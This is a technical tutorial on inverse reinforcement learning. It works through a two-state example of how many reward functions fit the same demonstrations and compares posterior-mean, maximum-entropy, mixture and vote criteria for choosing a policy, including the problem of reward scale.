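# Choosing a policy when many reward functions fit the demonstrations: posterior-mean, maximum-entropy and centroid criteria compared

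## The problem, and a two-state example

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, engineers try to infer what an agent wants from what it does. They record an expert at some task, such as a driver merging onto a motorway. An algorithm then searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour makes sense. A reward function gives a numerical score to each action in each situation, and a machine can use these scores to plan its own behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

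However, many reward functions usually fit the recorded behaviour. This does little harm while the machine does the expert's job in the expert's environment. In a different environment, these functions can reward opposite behaviour, so the engineer needs a rule for choosing a policy.

### States, actions and returns

Like reinforcement learning, IRL models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function r(s, a). At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives the reward and moves to the next state.

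An MDP with two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, a1 and a2, is enough to show the whole problem. In s1, a1 keeps the agent where it is and a2 moves it to s2. In s2 both actions keep it there, so an agent that leaves s1 never returns. This structure comes from a proof in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025). A reward function for this MDP is four numbers, (r11, r12, r21, r22), where the first digit gives the state and the second the action, so r12 is the reward of a2 in s1. All the rewards below lie between −1 and +1.

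A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always play a1" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, with each later reward shrunk by another factor of γ:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. A constant reward c collected forever adds up to c/(1 − γ), which is 10c here. Multiplying a return by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of the rewards, which is back on the scale from −1 to +1 and easier to compare.

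The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from s onwards. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′), summing over the next states s′.

V\* and Q\* are the value functions of an optimal policy, which has the highest value attainable. The advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Its size is the value the agent loses by taking action a once in state s and then acting optimally.

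### Two explanations for one behaviour

Suppose an expert starts in s1 and plays a1 at every step. The expert therefore stays in s1 for ever, and the recording contains no visit to s2. Take γ = 0.9 and consider two candidate rewards:

R1 = (1, −1, 0.8, 0.8)

R2 = (1, 1, −1, −1)

Playing a1 forever returns 10 under both R1 and R2. Under R1, s2 has value 8, so leaving s1 returns −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and the advantage of a2 in s1 is 6.2 − 10 = −3.8. Under R2, s2 has value −10, so leaving s1 returns 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, and the advantage is −8 − 10 = −18. Staying in s1 is optimal under both rewards, so both fit the expert's demonstrations.

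Both reward functions fit the demonstrations for any discount factor γ, not just 0.9. After multiplication by 1 − γ, staying is worth 1 under either function, while leaving is worth −1 + 1.8γ under R1 and 1 − 2γ under R2. Leaving is therefore never worth more than staying.

R1 and R2 explain the expert's behavior very differently. Under R1, s2 is only slightly worse than what the expert already has, but taking a2 in s1 is unpleasant. Under R2, either action is fine in s1, but s2 is dreadful. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. More recordings would not distinguish R1 from R2, since the expert would only play a1 again. Arora and Doshi credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with first noticing how bad the ambiguity can get. Even the reward (0, 0, 0, 0) fits,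 because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

Whether a reward fits the demonstrations depends on the behaviour model, which is the assumed link between the expert's reward and actions. The calculation above assumed an optimal expert. Two other common models allow some randomness. A soft-optimal expert maximises the return plus a bonus for unpredictability. A Boltzmann expert picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's optimal Q-value. A Boltzmann expert with reward R1 would stray into a2 more often than one with reward R2, because straying loses less return, so the frequency of these deviations would help distinguish the two rewards. But Lazzati and Metelli point out that under all three models, even a learner who knows the expert's policy exactly is left with a set of possible rewards. This feasible set contains all reward functions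 consistent with the demonstrations under a given behaviour model.

### Copying the expert, and planning somewhere else

The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes behavioural cloning, which directly replicates what the expert did, from IRL, which looks for the expert's hidden objective. Which one an engineer needs depends a good deal on where the machine will work.

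If the learned policy will be used where the expert worked, cloning the expert is enough in principle. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise by attaching a loss to each use of a reward. For imitation, a policy's loss is the gap between its return and the expert's, measured in the original environment under the true reward. A policy identical to the expert's has zero loss whatever the true reward is, so we don't need to know whether R1 or R2 is correct. Skalse and Abate similarly note that an engineer who uses IRL only for imitation need not care whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help with imitation.

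The ambiguity can matter if the engineer infers a reward and plans on it instead of replaying the actions. Planning on (0, 0, 0, 0) in the original environment could produce a policy that leaves s1 at once, which would perform very badly if R2 were true. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) states that ambiguity is harmless when any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result in the intended application. For planning in an unchanged environment, this condition holds if the expert plays every optimal action with positive probability. If such an expert only ever plays a1 in s1, then a2 must be strictly worse there, which rules out the zero reward.

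The usual reason for inferring a reward is transfer, meaning that the machine will act in an environment other than the expert's. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that a reward function transfers better than a policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless without changing the preferences behind it. Osa and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a reward for footstep planning from demonstrations, which let the planning strategy generalise to different terrain. The environment also changes when engineers collect demonstrations in a simulator and then deploy a robot in the real world.

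Russell's argument is about the expert's true reward, but IRL recovers only a feasible set of rewards that contains it. The expert acted in a source environment, and the new policy will act in a target environment. In the setting that Lazzati and Metelli study, the two share states and actions, but the target may have a different starting state, transitions or discount factor, and may limit some cost. Just one of these changes can mean that rewards in the feasible set have different optimal policies in the target.

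Two rewards that fit the same expert can call for different actions when the discount factor changes. The reward (0, 1, −0.5, −0.5) fits the expert at γ = 0.9, because a single reward of 1 does not make up for being stuck in s2. With γ = 0.1 and the same transitions, later rewards count for little, so the agent should take a2 under this reward but still stay under R2.

A constraint will do the same. If we forbid a1 in s1 and change nothing else, the agent has to move to s2 and choose between two actions the expert never had occasion to try. The rewards (1, −1, 0.8, 0.2) and (1, −1, 0.2, 0.8) both fit the demonstrations, but they make different actions optimal in s2.

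### Swapping the actions

The clearest disagreement comes from changing the transitions. In the target used from here on, the effects of a1 and a2 in s1 are swapped, so a1 moves the agent to s2 and a2 keeps it in s1. Nothing changes in s2, the agent again starts in s1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli use the same idea in their simulations, on a ten-by-ten grid where the arrow actions move the agent in the opposite direction in the target.

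The agent has two options to compare. It can go, playing a1 once and then remaining in s2, or it can stay, playing a2 forever. R1 and R2 each assign the same reward to both actions in s2, so it does not matter yet which action the agent plays there. Going collects r11 once and the s2 reward at every later step. Its return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 under R1 and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 under R2. Staying collects r12 at every step.

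| Policy in the target | Scaled return under R1 | Scaled return under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.82 | −0.8 |
| Stay | −1 | 1 |

The agent should go under R1 and stay under R2. A policy's regret under a given reward is the return lost by using it instead of the best policy for that reward. Staying when R1 is true has a regret of 1.82, and going when R2 is true has a regret of 1.8. The largest conceivable regret is 2.

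Arora and Doshi explain why a measure based on returns is preferable to comparing reward functions directly or counting the states in which two policies differ. Two reward functions can differ in every value and still have the same optimal policies, for instance when one is a positive multiple of the other. Counting states can mislead because the action in a single state may determine the return. Going and staying, for example, differ only in state s1.

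Copying the expert does not solve the problem, because copying is now ambiguous. In the source, the expert remained in s1 by playing a1. In the target, an agent that plays a1 leaves s1, and it must play a2 to remain there. We therefore cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the expert cared about playing a1 or about remaining in s1.

Theory suggests that the example is, if anything, mild, and not the result of an unlucky pair of rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that may also depend on the state an action leads to. They prove that wherever the transition probabilities of source and target differ, one can set the expected reward in the target to any value without changing the Q-values in the source, and so without changing the behaviour of an optimal, soft-optimal or Boltzmann expert there. In the two-state source, a1 never leads from s1 to s2, so the reward for that transition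 could be anything, and in the target it is the only reward that a1 can earn in s1. Writing rewards as r(s, a) rules this out, because a1 in s1 then earns r11 wherever it leads, but R1 and R2 still disagree.

Watching experts in several environments narrows the set, but less reliably than one would hope. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constructed another two-state case, in which the true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. They place one soft-optimal expert in an environment where actions don't affect where the agent ends up, and a second in an environment where actions affect it only very slightly. The exact negative of the true reward then fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly, so a learner with a finite number of recordings could well choose it.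 In a third environment, where the agent can stay in the good state or leave it, planning with the negated reward favours leaving. Under earlier results, which assumed exact knowledge of both experts' policies, the two training environments differ enough to guarantee transfer.

An engineer who can't collect more data has four options. The first is to pick any reward in the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one. The second is to weight the rewards in the set and choose the policy with the lowest average regret, which reduces to planning on a single averaged reward. The third is to maximise entropy by choosing the most random policy that still matches chosen statistics of the expert's behaviour. The fourth, and most cautious, is to choose the policy whose largest regret over the feasible set is smallest.

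According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods do the first of these. They object that nothing justifies the particular reward such a method picks, and that the method doesn't estimate the loss this choice might cause. In the two-state example, a method that picked R1 would send the agent to s2, and one that picked R2 would keep it in s1. Neither would report that the other reward fits the demonstrations just as well.

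## Working out which rewards fit the demonstrations

Before choosing among rewards, an engineer has to know which ones are in the feasible set. For each of the three behaviour models, Lazzati and Metelli give a formula that generates every reward consistent with the expert's policy and no others. The formulas assume that the engineer knows this policy exactly and that the expert visits every state, but real recordings often satisfy neither condition.

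### One formula for three kinds of expert

Rearranging the definitions of the advantage and the Q-value gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a).

The first two terms together are a potential shaping term. It depends only on how valuable the states are, and the expert's policy alone does not reveal that. The last term is the advantage, which each behaviour model ties to the expert's policy π in its own way:

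- Optimal expert: A(s, a) = 0 for the actions the expert plays, and any number ≤ 0 for the others.
- Soft-optimal expert: A(s, a) = λ log π(a|s), where λ is the weight of the bonus for unpredictability.
- Boltzmann expert: A(s, a) = β log [π(a|s) / max π(a′|s)], where the maximum runs over the actions in s and a larger β means a noisier expert.

A Boltzmann expert plays each action with probability proportional to exp(A\*(s, a)/β). The best action has an advantage of zero, so dividing an action's probability by the largest probability in that state leaves exp(A\*(s, a)/β). Taking the logarithm gives the formula for the Boltzmann case.

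*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves the soft-optimal case, which needs a longer proof. A soft-optimal expert's value function satisfies V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the sum is over actions, and the expert's policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so every reward that fits has the required form.

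It remains to show that V can be any function at all. Take arbitrary numbers v(s), build a reward from them with the formula, and let V be the soft value function that this reward really produces. Writing g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ and substituting gives

exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ p(s′|s, a) g(s′)).

In the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are all at least exp(γ min g). So min g ≥ γ min g, and because γ < 1, min g cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive. Therefore g is zero everywhere, which means V equals v and the expert's policy is soft-optimal for the reward.

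### The size and shape of the set

With S states and A actions, a reward function is a list of SA numbers. Cao and colleagues count how many of these numbers a soft-optimal policy leaves undetermined. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies A − 1 independent numbers per state, or S(A − 1) in all. The S undetermined numbers are the values V(s). The same count applies to a Boltzmann expert.

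An optimal expert who plays a single action in each state reveals less about the reward. The S state values are free, and so are the S(A − 1) advantages of the unplayed actions, as long as none is positive. The feasible set then has all SA dimensions, because the demonstrations only supply inequalities. In the two-state example, the reward has four free numbers with an optimal expert and two with either kind of noisy expert.

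All three sets are convex, meaning any weighted average of two rewards in a set is also in that set. This is because averaging the two value functions does not change the terms fixed by the policy, and an average of non-positive advantages is still non-positive.

The sets are also unbounded. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ) without changing the behaviour. With an optimal expert, one can also multiply the whole reward by any positive number. If R1 and R2 fit, so do 1000 × R1 and 1000 × R2, and the regret of going or staying in the target grows a thousandfold. Lazzati and Metelli construct a case in which every policy has unlimited worst-case regret, so minimising it cannot favour one policy over another. Averaging also fails, because a uniform distribution cannot cover an unbounded set. Both approaches therefore need a bound on the rewards, such as the range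 from −1 to +1 used here.

### The set in the two-state example

In the two-state source, staying in s1 returns r11/(1 − γ). Leaving would earn r12 once and then the better of the two s2 rewards at every later step. Staying is optimal when

r11 ≥ (1 − γ) r12 + γ max(r21, r22).

At γ = 0.9, r12 has a weight of 0.1. As γ approaches 1, this weight goes to 0 and the condition becomes r11 ≥ max(r21, r22), so r12 can take any value. One third of all rewards with entries between −1 and +1 satisfy this condition, because r11, r21 and r22 are equally likely to be the largest of the three. Lazzati and Metelli derive the stricter condition r11 ≥ r21 ≥ r22 for an expert who would also play a1 in s2, but the expert never visits s2 in these recordings.

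r21 and r22 can each take any value, as long as r12 is low enough to keep the agent from leaving s1. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version: rewards in states that an optimal expert never visits are effectively unconstrained, although the rewards for moving into those states may have to offset them. If rewards are bounded, they can offset only so much. For example, if r11 = 0 and γ = 0.9, then even with r12 at its minimum of −1, neither reward in s2 can exceed 0.11.

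Soft-optimal and Boltzmann experts choose every action with nonzero probability, so enough demonstrations will include every state they can reach. Only the rewards in unreachable states are then completely unconstrained by the demonstrations.

### Why shaping matters only after the move

Suppose we add a shaping term V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) to a reward and run any policy in the source. Each step adds V at the current state and subtracts the discounted expected V at the next state. The following step adds that amount back in expectation, so everything cancels except V at the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

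In the target, the agent moves according to different transition probabilities p′, but the shaping term still contains the source probabilities p. The cancellation is incomplete, and each action in effect earns an extra reward of

γ Σ [p′(s′|s, a) − p(s′|s, a)] V(s′).

This is zero where the transitions are unchanged. Elsewhere it depends on V, which the demonstrations leave open.

The two-state example shows how much this can matter. Adding the shaping term with V(s1) = 0 and V(s2) = −2 to R1 = (1, −1, 0.8, 0.8) raises the reward of a2 in s1 by 1.8 and lowers both rewards in s2 by 0.2, which gives R3 = (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6).

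| Reward | Value of s1 and s2 in the source | Advantage of a2 in s1, source | Scaled return of going, target | Scaled return of staying, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10 and 8 | −3.8 | 0.82 | −1 |
| R3 | 10 and 6 | −3.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| R2 | 10 and −10 | −18 | −0.8 | 1 |

A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 would choose a2 in s1 about 2.2% of the time under R1 and about once in 66 million choices under R2. The agent should go under R1 and stay under R3, but no number of recordings would distinguish R1 from R3, because their advantages in the source are identical.

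As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP. This is consistent with the transfer failure above because their theorem allows rewards to depend on the state an action actually leads to. The shaping term then changes with the transitions and still cancels, whereas a reward written as r(s, a) has the source's average next value built in. Letting rewards depend on the next state still does not ensure that they transfer, because it introduces the ambiguity described earlier about transitions that never occur in the source.

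### What would pin the reward down

One way to shrink the set is to assume more about the reward. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and Russell did this in 2000, in one of the first papers on IRL, by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. They described all such rewards that make a given deterministic policy optimal. Many rewards remained, so they used linear programming to choose the one that separates the expert's policy most clearly from the alternatives.

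In the two-state example, this assumption happens to be enough to identify an optimal policy in the target. It requires r11 = r12 and r21 = r22, which reduces the feasibility condition to s1 being at least as good as s2, so staying in s1 is optimal. R2 meets the assumption, while R1 and R3 do not. But the assumption works by ruling out in advance that the expert cares about the action itself, and Skalse and colleagues caution that such a restriction may not be warranted.

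Another way is to watch experts with the same reward in more than one setting. Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal experts are enough to identify the reward up to an added constant, if their discount factors or transitions differ in the right way. The constant doesn't matter because it changes every policy's return equally. The condition on the settings is easiest to understand in terms of shaping, as explained in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Identification fails if shaping the true reward one way in the first setting and another way in the second can produce the same wrong reward.

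In the two-state MDP, any change of discount factor meets the condition, and so does swapping the actions. The same reasoning applies to Boltzmann experts, whose feasible sets are also a fixed term plus shaping. For a second Boltzmann expert with a discount factor of 0.5 and again β = 1, the advantage of a2 in s1 is −2.2 under R1 and −0.6 under R3. This expert would play a2 about 10% of the time under R1 and 35% under R3, a difference that is easy to detect.

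If the second expert's discount factor were 0.89, the frequencies would be 2.6% and 3.1%, and telling them apart would take thousands of observations. Cao and colleagues point out that identification in practice depends on how well conditioned the equations are, that is, on how much a small error in the estimated policies changes the solution. The near-perfect fit of a negated reward in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example is an extreme case of this difficulty.

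Cao and colleagues show that one expert in one environment may be enough if the expert has a fixed number of steps, the reward does not change over time and the engineer knows the final payoff. In the two-state MDP, two steps suffice. No steps follow the last one, so a soft-optimal expert's choices there show how the immediate rewards within each state compare. On the first step, the choice between staying and leaving shows how the two states compare.

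These results rely on the expert's randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends identification with several experts to other smooth forms of randomness, but not to experts who always take the best action or depart from it only in occasional uniformly random choices. Such experts' policies show which action is best but not by how much, so a second optimal expert only adds more inequalities that the reward must satisfy. With suitably chosen environments, these can still greatly narrow the set of possible rewards. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh, who recovered rewards that depend only on the state, up to scale and an added constant.

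Demonstrations from sub-optimal experts can also help rule out rewards if the engineer knows a limit on how much return each expert loses. *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, 2024) describes a method that adds such demonstrations. Suppose a second person in the two-state source leaves s1 at once, and the engineer knows that this reduces their return by at most 5. Leaving reduces return by 3.8 under R1 and R3 but by 18 under R2, so the engineer can rule out R2.

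Lazzati and Metelli note in their work on robustness that each source of information has its own feasible set, and that the true reward must lie in the intersection of these sets. Some sources narrow down the reward much more than demonstrations do. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short pieces of behaviour and whose mistakes follow a Boltzmann model with a known rate. If this person compares a single step with doing nothing, the odds of preferring the step determine its reward. Unlimited comparisons of this kind would determine the reward of every possible transition.

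### Estimating the set from finite recordings

So far the expert's policy and the transition probabilities have been known exactly. In practice, an engineer has to estimate both by counting, and the formulas are sensitive to rare events because they take logarithms of probabilities. Suppose the expert is a Boltzmann expert with reward R1 and β = 1, and the recordings contain 100 choices in s1. The true advantage of a2 is −3.8. If the expert plays a2 once, the estimate is −4.6, and if the expert plays it four times, the estimate is −3.2. There is an 11% chance that the expert never plays a2, in which case the estimate is minus infinity and no finite reward fits.

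Metelli credits a 2021 paper of his with making the feasible set the object to estimate. The algorithm returns a set of rewards and leaves the choice among them for later. Measuring its error requires a distance between sets, and in 2023 Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli used the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. They proved a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm needs. They also showed that if the engineer can sample any action in any state from a simulator, sampling them all equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this bound.

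Most engineers have only a fixed collection of recordings, which makes the problem harder. In the two-state example, the optimal expert never plays a2 in s1, so the recordings don't show where a2 leads. If it leads to s2, the feasible set is the one above. If it leads back to s1, the condition is r11 ≥ r12, and the rewards in s2 do not matter. More recordings of the same expert would not help. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore defines a new kind of feasible set that reflects what fixed data can and cannot show, and gives two efficient algorithms for estimating it. One, PIRLO, uses a form of pessimism to control which rewards the estimated set includes.

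*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates one representative reward instead of the whole set. For a soft-optimal expert, it uses least squares to select one reward from all those that differ by shaping, and it proves finite-sample guarantees for recovering that reward. However, a precise estimate of this reward is not evidence that it matches the expert's true reward, and two rewards from the same family, such as R1 and R3, can lead to opposite policies in the target.

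### When the behaviour model is false

Everything above also assumes that the behaviour model is right. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann, and they leave the consequences to future work. Skalse and Abate later studied how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong. In the two-state example, the damage depends heavily on which part of the model is false.

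Assuming the wrong noise level β does little harm. If β is 1 and the engineer assumes 2, every inferred advantage doubles. The new feasible set is the old one with every reward multiplied by 2, which doesn't change any optimal policy. The error matters only when something else fixes the scale of the rewards, such as a limit on their size.

Treating a noisy expert as optimal is much worse. Suppose the Boltzmann expert with reward R1 plays a2 in s1 just once. Under the optimal model, every action played has an advantage of zero, so the engineer must conclude that staying and leaving are equally good, which excludes the true reward, R1. One remedy is to keep every reward under which the expert's return is within some tolerance t of the best possible, a looser model that Lazzati and Metelli include in their framework. This expert loses about 0.7 on average out of a possible 10, so a tolerance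 of 1 would keep R1 but also enlarge the set of rewards that fit.

Mistaking a Boltzmann expert for a soft-optimal one is a subtler error. Under R1, the expert is indifferent between the actions in s2 and chooses each half the time. The soft-optimal model adds an entropy bonus for this randomness, worth 0.69 per step when λ = 1. In that model, the bonus therefore accounts for part of the appeal of s2, and the reward accounts for too little. No choice of V makes up for the difference, so R1 is again excluded.

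Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse the conclusion. Under the earlier reward (0, 1, −0.5, −0.5), an expert with a discount factor of 0.1 leaves s1. An engineer who assumes γ = 0.9 and an optimal expert would look for rewards with 0.1 × r12 + 0.9 × max(r21, r22) ≥ r11. The true reward fails this test, since the left side is −0.35 and the right side is 0. The engineer would therefore reject it and mistake the expert's short-sightedness for a liking for s2.

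Demonstrations in one environment cannot expose such errors in the soft-optimal model, because Cao and colleagues prove that any policy that gives each action a positive probability has a reward that fits it. With two environments, their theorem allows for the case where no reward fits both experts. In the two-state example, two environments give four independent action probabilities, but the reward has only three unknowns once we ignore the added constant, so one equation is left to test the model. If that equation fails by more than sampling error can explain, some assumption is false, but the failure does not show which.

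## What averaging over rewards does, and when it misleads

To average over a feasible set, an engineer gives each reward in it a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weights might be posterior probabilities or an even spread over a bounded part of the set. The aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected regret, which is the weighted average of its regret under each reward. The engineer can find this policy by planning once, on the weighted average of the rewards. Regret compares a policy with the best one for each reward, but this method doesn't require computing those best policies, which is useful because the set may contain infinitely many rewards.

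### Why one averaged reward is enough

A policy's return is linear in the reward. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. The shares add up to 1, and the scaled return is

J(π, r) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a).

The shares depend on the policy, the transitions, the starting state and the discount factor, but not on the reward. In the two-state target, going gives a share of 0.1 to a1 in s1 and 0.9 to s2, whichever reward is true.

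Let w(r) be the weight of reward r, and let r̄ = Σ w(r) r be the mean reward. The expected regret of π is

Σ w(r) [max J(π′, r) − J(π, r)] = Σ w(r) max J(π′, r) − J(π, r̄),

where each maximum runs over all policies π′. Linearity gives the last term, because averaging the returns of a fixed policy is the same as taking its return under the averaged reward. The other term on the right does not contain π, so the choice of policy cannot change it. Expected regret is therefore lowest for the policy with the highest J(π, r̄), which is the optimal policy for the mean reward. For a continuous set of rewards, integrals replace the sums.

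Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved this for rewards that depend only on the state. They combine a policy's regrets from every starting state using a p-norm. They state the theorem for every p, but it can fail when p is larger than 1. It does hold for p = 1, which adds up the regrets, and for a single starting state.

Suppose there are two starting states and two equally likely rewards, X and Y. In one state, the option that is better on average has a regret of 1 under X and 0 under Y, while the alternative has 0 under X and 1.1 under Y. In the other state, the regrets under X and Y are swapped. The optimal policy for the mean reward takes the better option in both states, so its largest regret is 1 whichever reward is true. If the policy instead takes the alternative in one state, both regrets fall under the same reward, so the largest regret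 is 1.1 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 0.55 on average. The theorem is therefore not a reliable guide for an engineer who cares about the worst starting state.

The proof also covers a fixed constraint, such as a cap on some cost, because the constraint only removes policies and every maximum is then taken over those that remain. The constraint has to be the same for every reward. The proof would not apply to a requirement to reach 90% of the best return under the true reward, because that would allow different policies under different rewards. Lazzati and Metelli state the constrained version, for any weighting, as Proposition 4.5 of their paper on reward centroids. The preprint gives the averaged reward as the integral of w(r) alone, which would be a single number. It should be the integral of r w(r), and the centroid formula just after the proposition does include the factor r.

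Engineers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the type of ground a robot crosses. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) points out that the return is then linear in the feature weights too. It is therefore enough to average those weights. This shortcut does not work for a neural network, because its output is not linear in its parameters, so the engineer has to average the rewards that the sampled networks produce.

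### Three kinds of average

Lazzati and Metelli describe their criterion as selecting the "average" policy among those that the rewards induce. They plan on the mean reward, but "average" policy could also mean a mixture of the policies that are optimal for each reward, or the result of a vote among them. These three methods can give different results.

Suppose an agent has to choose between options A, B and C. They are worth 1, 0 and 0.6 under reward X, and 0, 1 and 0.6 under reward Y. X and Y are equally likely, so the mean values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

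| Procedure | Choice | Regret under X | Regret under Y | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan on the mean reward | C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mix the optimal policies | A or B, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vote, with the tie going to A | A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

C is not the best option under either reward, so neither a mixture nor a vote would select it. It still has the lowest expected regret as long as the probability of X is between 0.4 and 0.6. If X had a probability of 0.51, A would win the vote with an expected regret of 0.49, because voting doesn't account for how much is at stake under each reward.

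When the agent acts more than once, the effect of mixing also depends on how often it randomises. In the two-state target, if the agent tossed a coin once at the start to decide between going and staying for good, it would spend 55% of its discounted time in s1. If it tossed the coin again at every step, it would soon leave, and the share would be only 18%. An engineer who averages the action probabilities state by state gets the second result, even if they intended to give going and staying equal time.

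One advantage of mixtures and votes is that, unlike the mean, they do not depend on the scale of each reward. They use only the optimal policy for each reward, and multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its optimal policies.

### The units of a reward

Suppose R1 has a weight of 0.4 and R2 has a weight of 0.6. The mean reward is then

0.4 × (1, −1, 0.8, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 1, −1, −1) = (1, 0.2, −0.28, −0.28).

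In the target, staying returns 0.2 and going returns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.28) = −0.152, so the agent should stay.

If the expert is optimal, 2 × R1 fits the demonstrations exactly as well as R1. But doubling R1 while keeping the weights the same changes the mean reward to (1.4, −0.2, 0.04, 0.04). Staying now returns −0.2 and going returns 0.176, so the agent should go. Increasing R1 by about 48% is enough to switch the choice from staying to going.

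Limiting rewards to between −1 and +1 doesn't prevent this. It rules out doubling R1, but the engineer can halve R2 instead, and the agent should again choose to go.

Economists have a similar difficulty comparing different people's utility functions. In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a person's choices between gambles determine a utility function only up to a positive multiple and an added constant, so we cannot infer from those choices whether one person has more to lose than another. R1 and R2 are possible preferences of the same expert, but their relative scale is just as undetermined. We know that an expert with reward R1 would stay in s1, but not how much a mistake would matter if R1 were true compared with a mistake if R2 were true.

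The added constant is harmless for expected regret, since it changes every policy's return equally. Only the relative scale of the rewards needs fixing.

### Choosing a common scale

One rule is to rescale every reward so that its largest absolute entry is 1, as is already true of R1 and R2. Another is to equalise the gap between the best and worst returns, so that every reward has the same amount at stake. This gap depends on the environment. In the target it is 1.82 under R1 and 1.8 under R2, so equalising it changes almost nothing. In the source, the scaled return under R1 is 1 for staying and 0.62 for leaving, a gap of 0.38, while the gap under R2 is again 1.8. Equalising the gaps in the source makes R1 4.7 times larger relative to R2, and the agent should then go.

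*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a prior under which the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 across the states. This separates the scale of the reward from the parameter for how noisy the expert is. We can apply the idea to state-action pairs here by shifting R1 and R2 so that the lowest entry of each is 0, then dividing each by its total.

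| Scaling rule | Size of R1 relative to R2 | Choice at weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry is 1 | 1 | Stay |
| Entries add up to 1, after the shift | 0.71 | Stay |
| Equal gap in the target | 0.99 | Stay |
| Equal gap in the source | 4.7 | Go |

A fixed total has its own problem because it depends on how the engineer divides the world into states. Suppose the weights were 0.6 on R1 and 0.4 on R2. With entries that add up to 1, the agent should go. If the engineer described s2 as two identical states instead of one, the total for R1 would grow, so its entries would be scaled down and the agent should stay, even though the available outcomes would be the same.

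Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face the same question when they compare rival ethical theories. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued that the best way to give the theories equal influence is to scale each theory's values to have the same variance across the options. To apply this rule to reward functions, an engineer would have to decide which policies to include in the variance and how to weight them. If the only policies are going and staying, weighted equally, the rule is the same as equalising the gap between their values. Adding near-copies of one policy would change the result.

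The more serious objection to equalising stakes is that the stakes may really be unequal. If the expert hardly cares what happens, rescaling the expert's reward to the same gap as the others exaggerates what the agent could lose. The zero reward has no gap, so it cannot be rescaled this way at all. Leaving the rewards as they are assumes instead that the numbers the engineer happened to write down are already comparable. Demonstrations from an optimal expert cannot test either assumption.

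A Boltzmann expert's mistakes can provide a unit for reward. With β = 1, the expert would leave s1 2.2% of the time under R1 but only 0.05% of the time under 2 × R1, so enough recordings would distinguish the two. The engineer doesn't need to know β, as long as it is the same under every candidate reward. However, this unit measures how consistently the expert acts, which is a poor guide to how much the outcome matters if the expert could be either a careful person with weak preferences or a careless person with strong ones.

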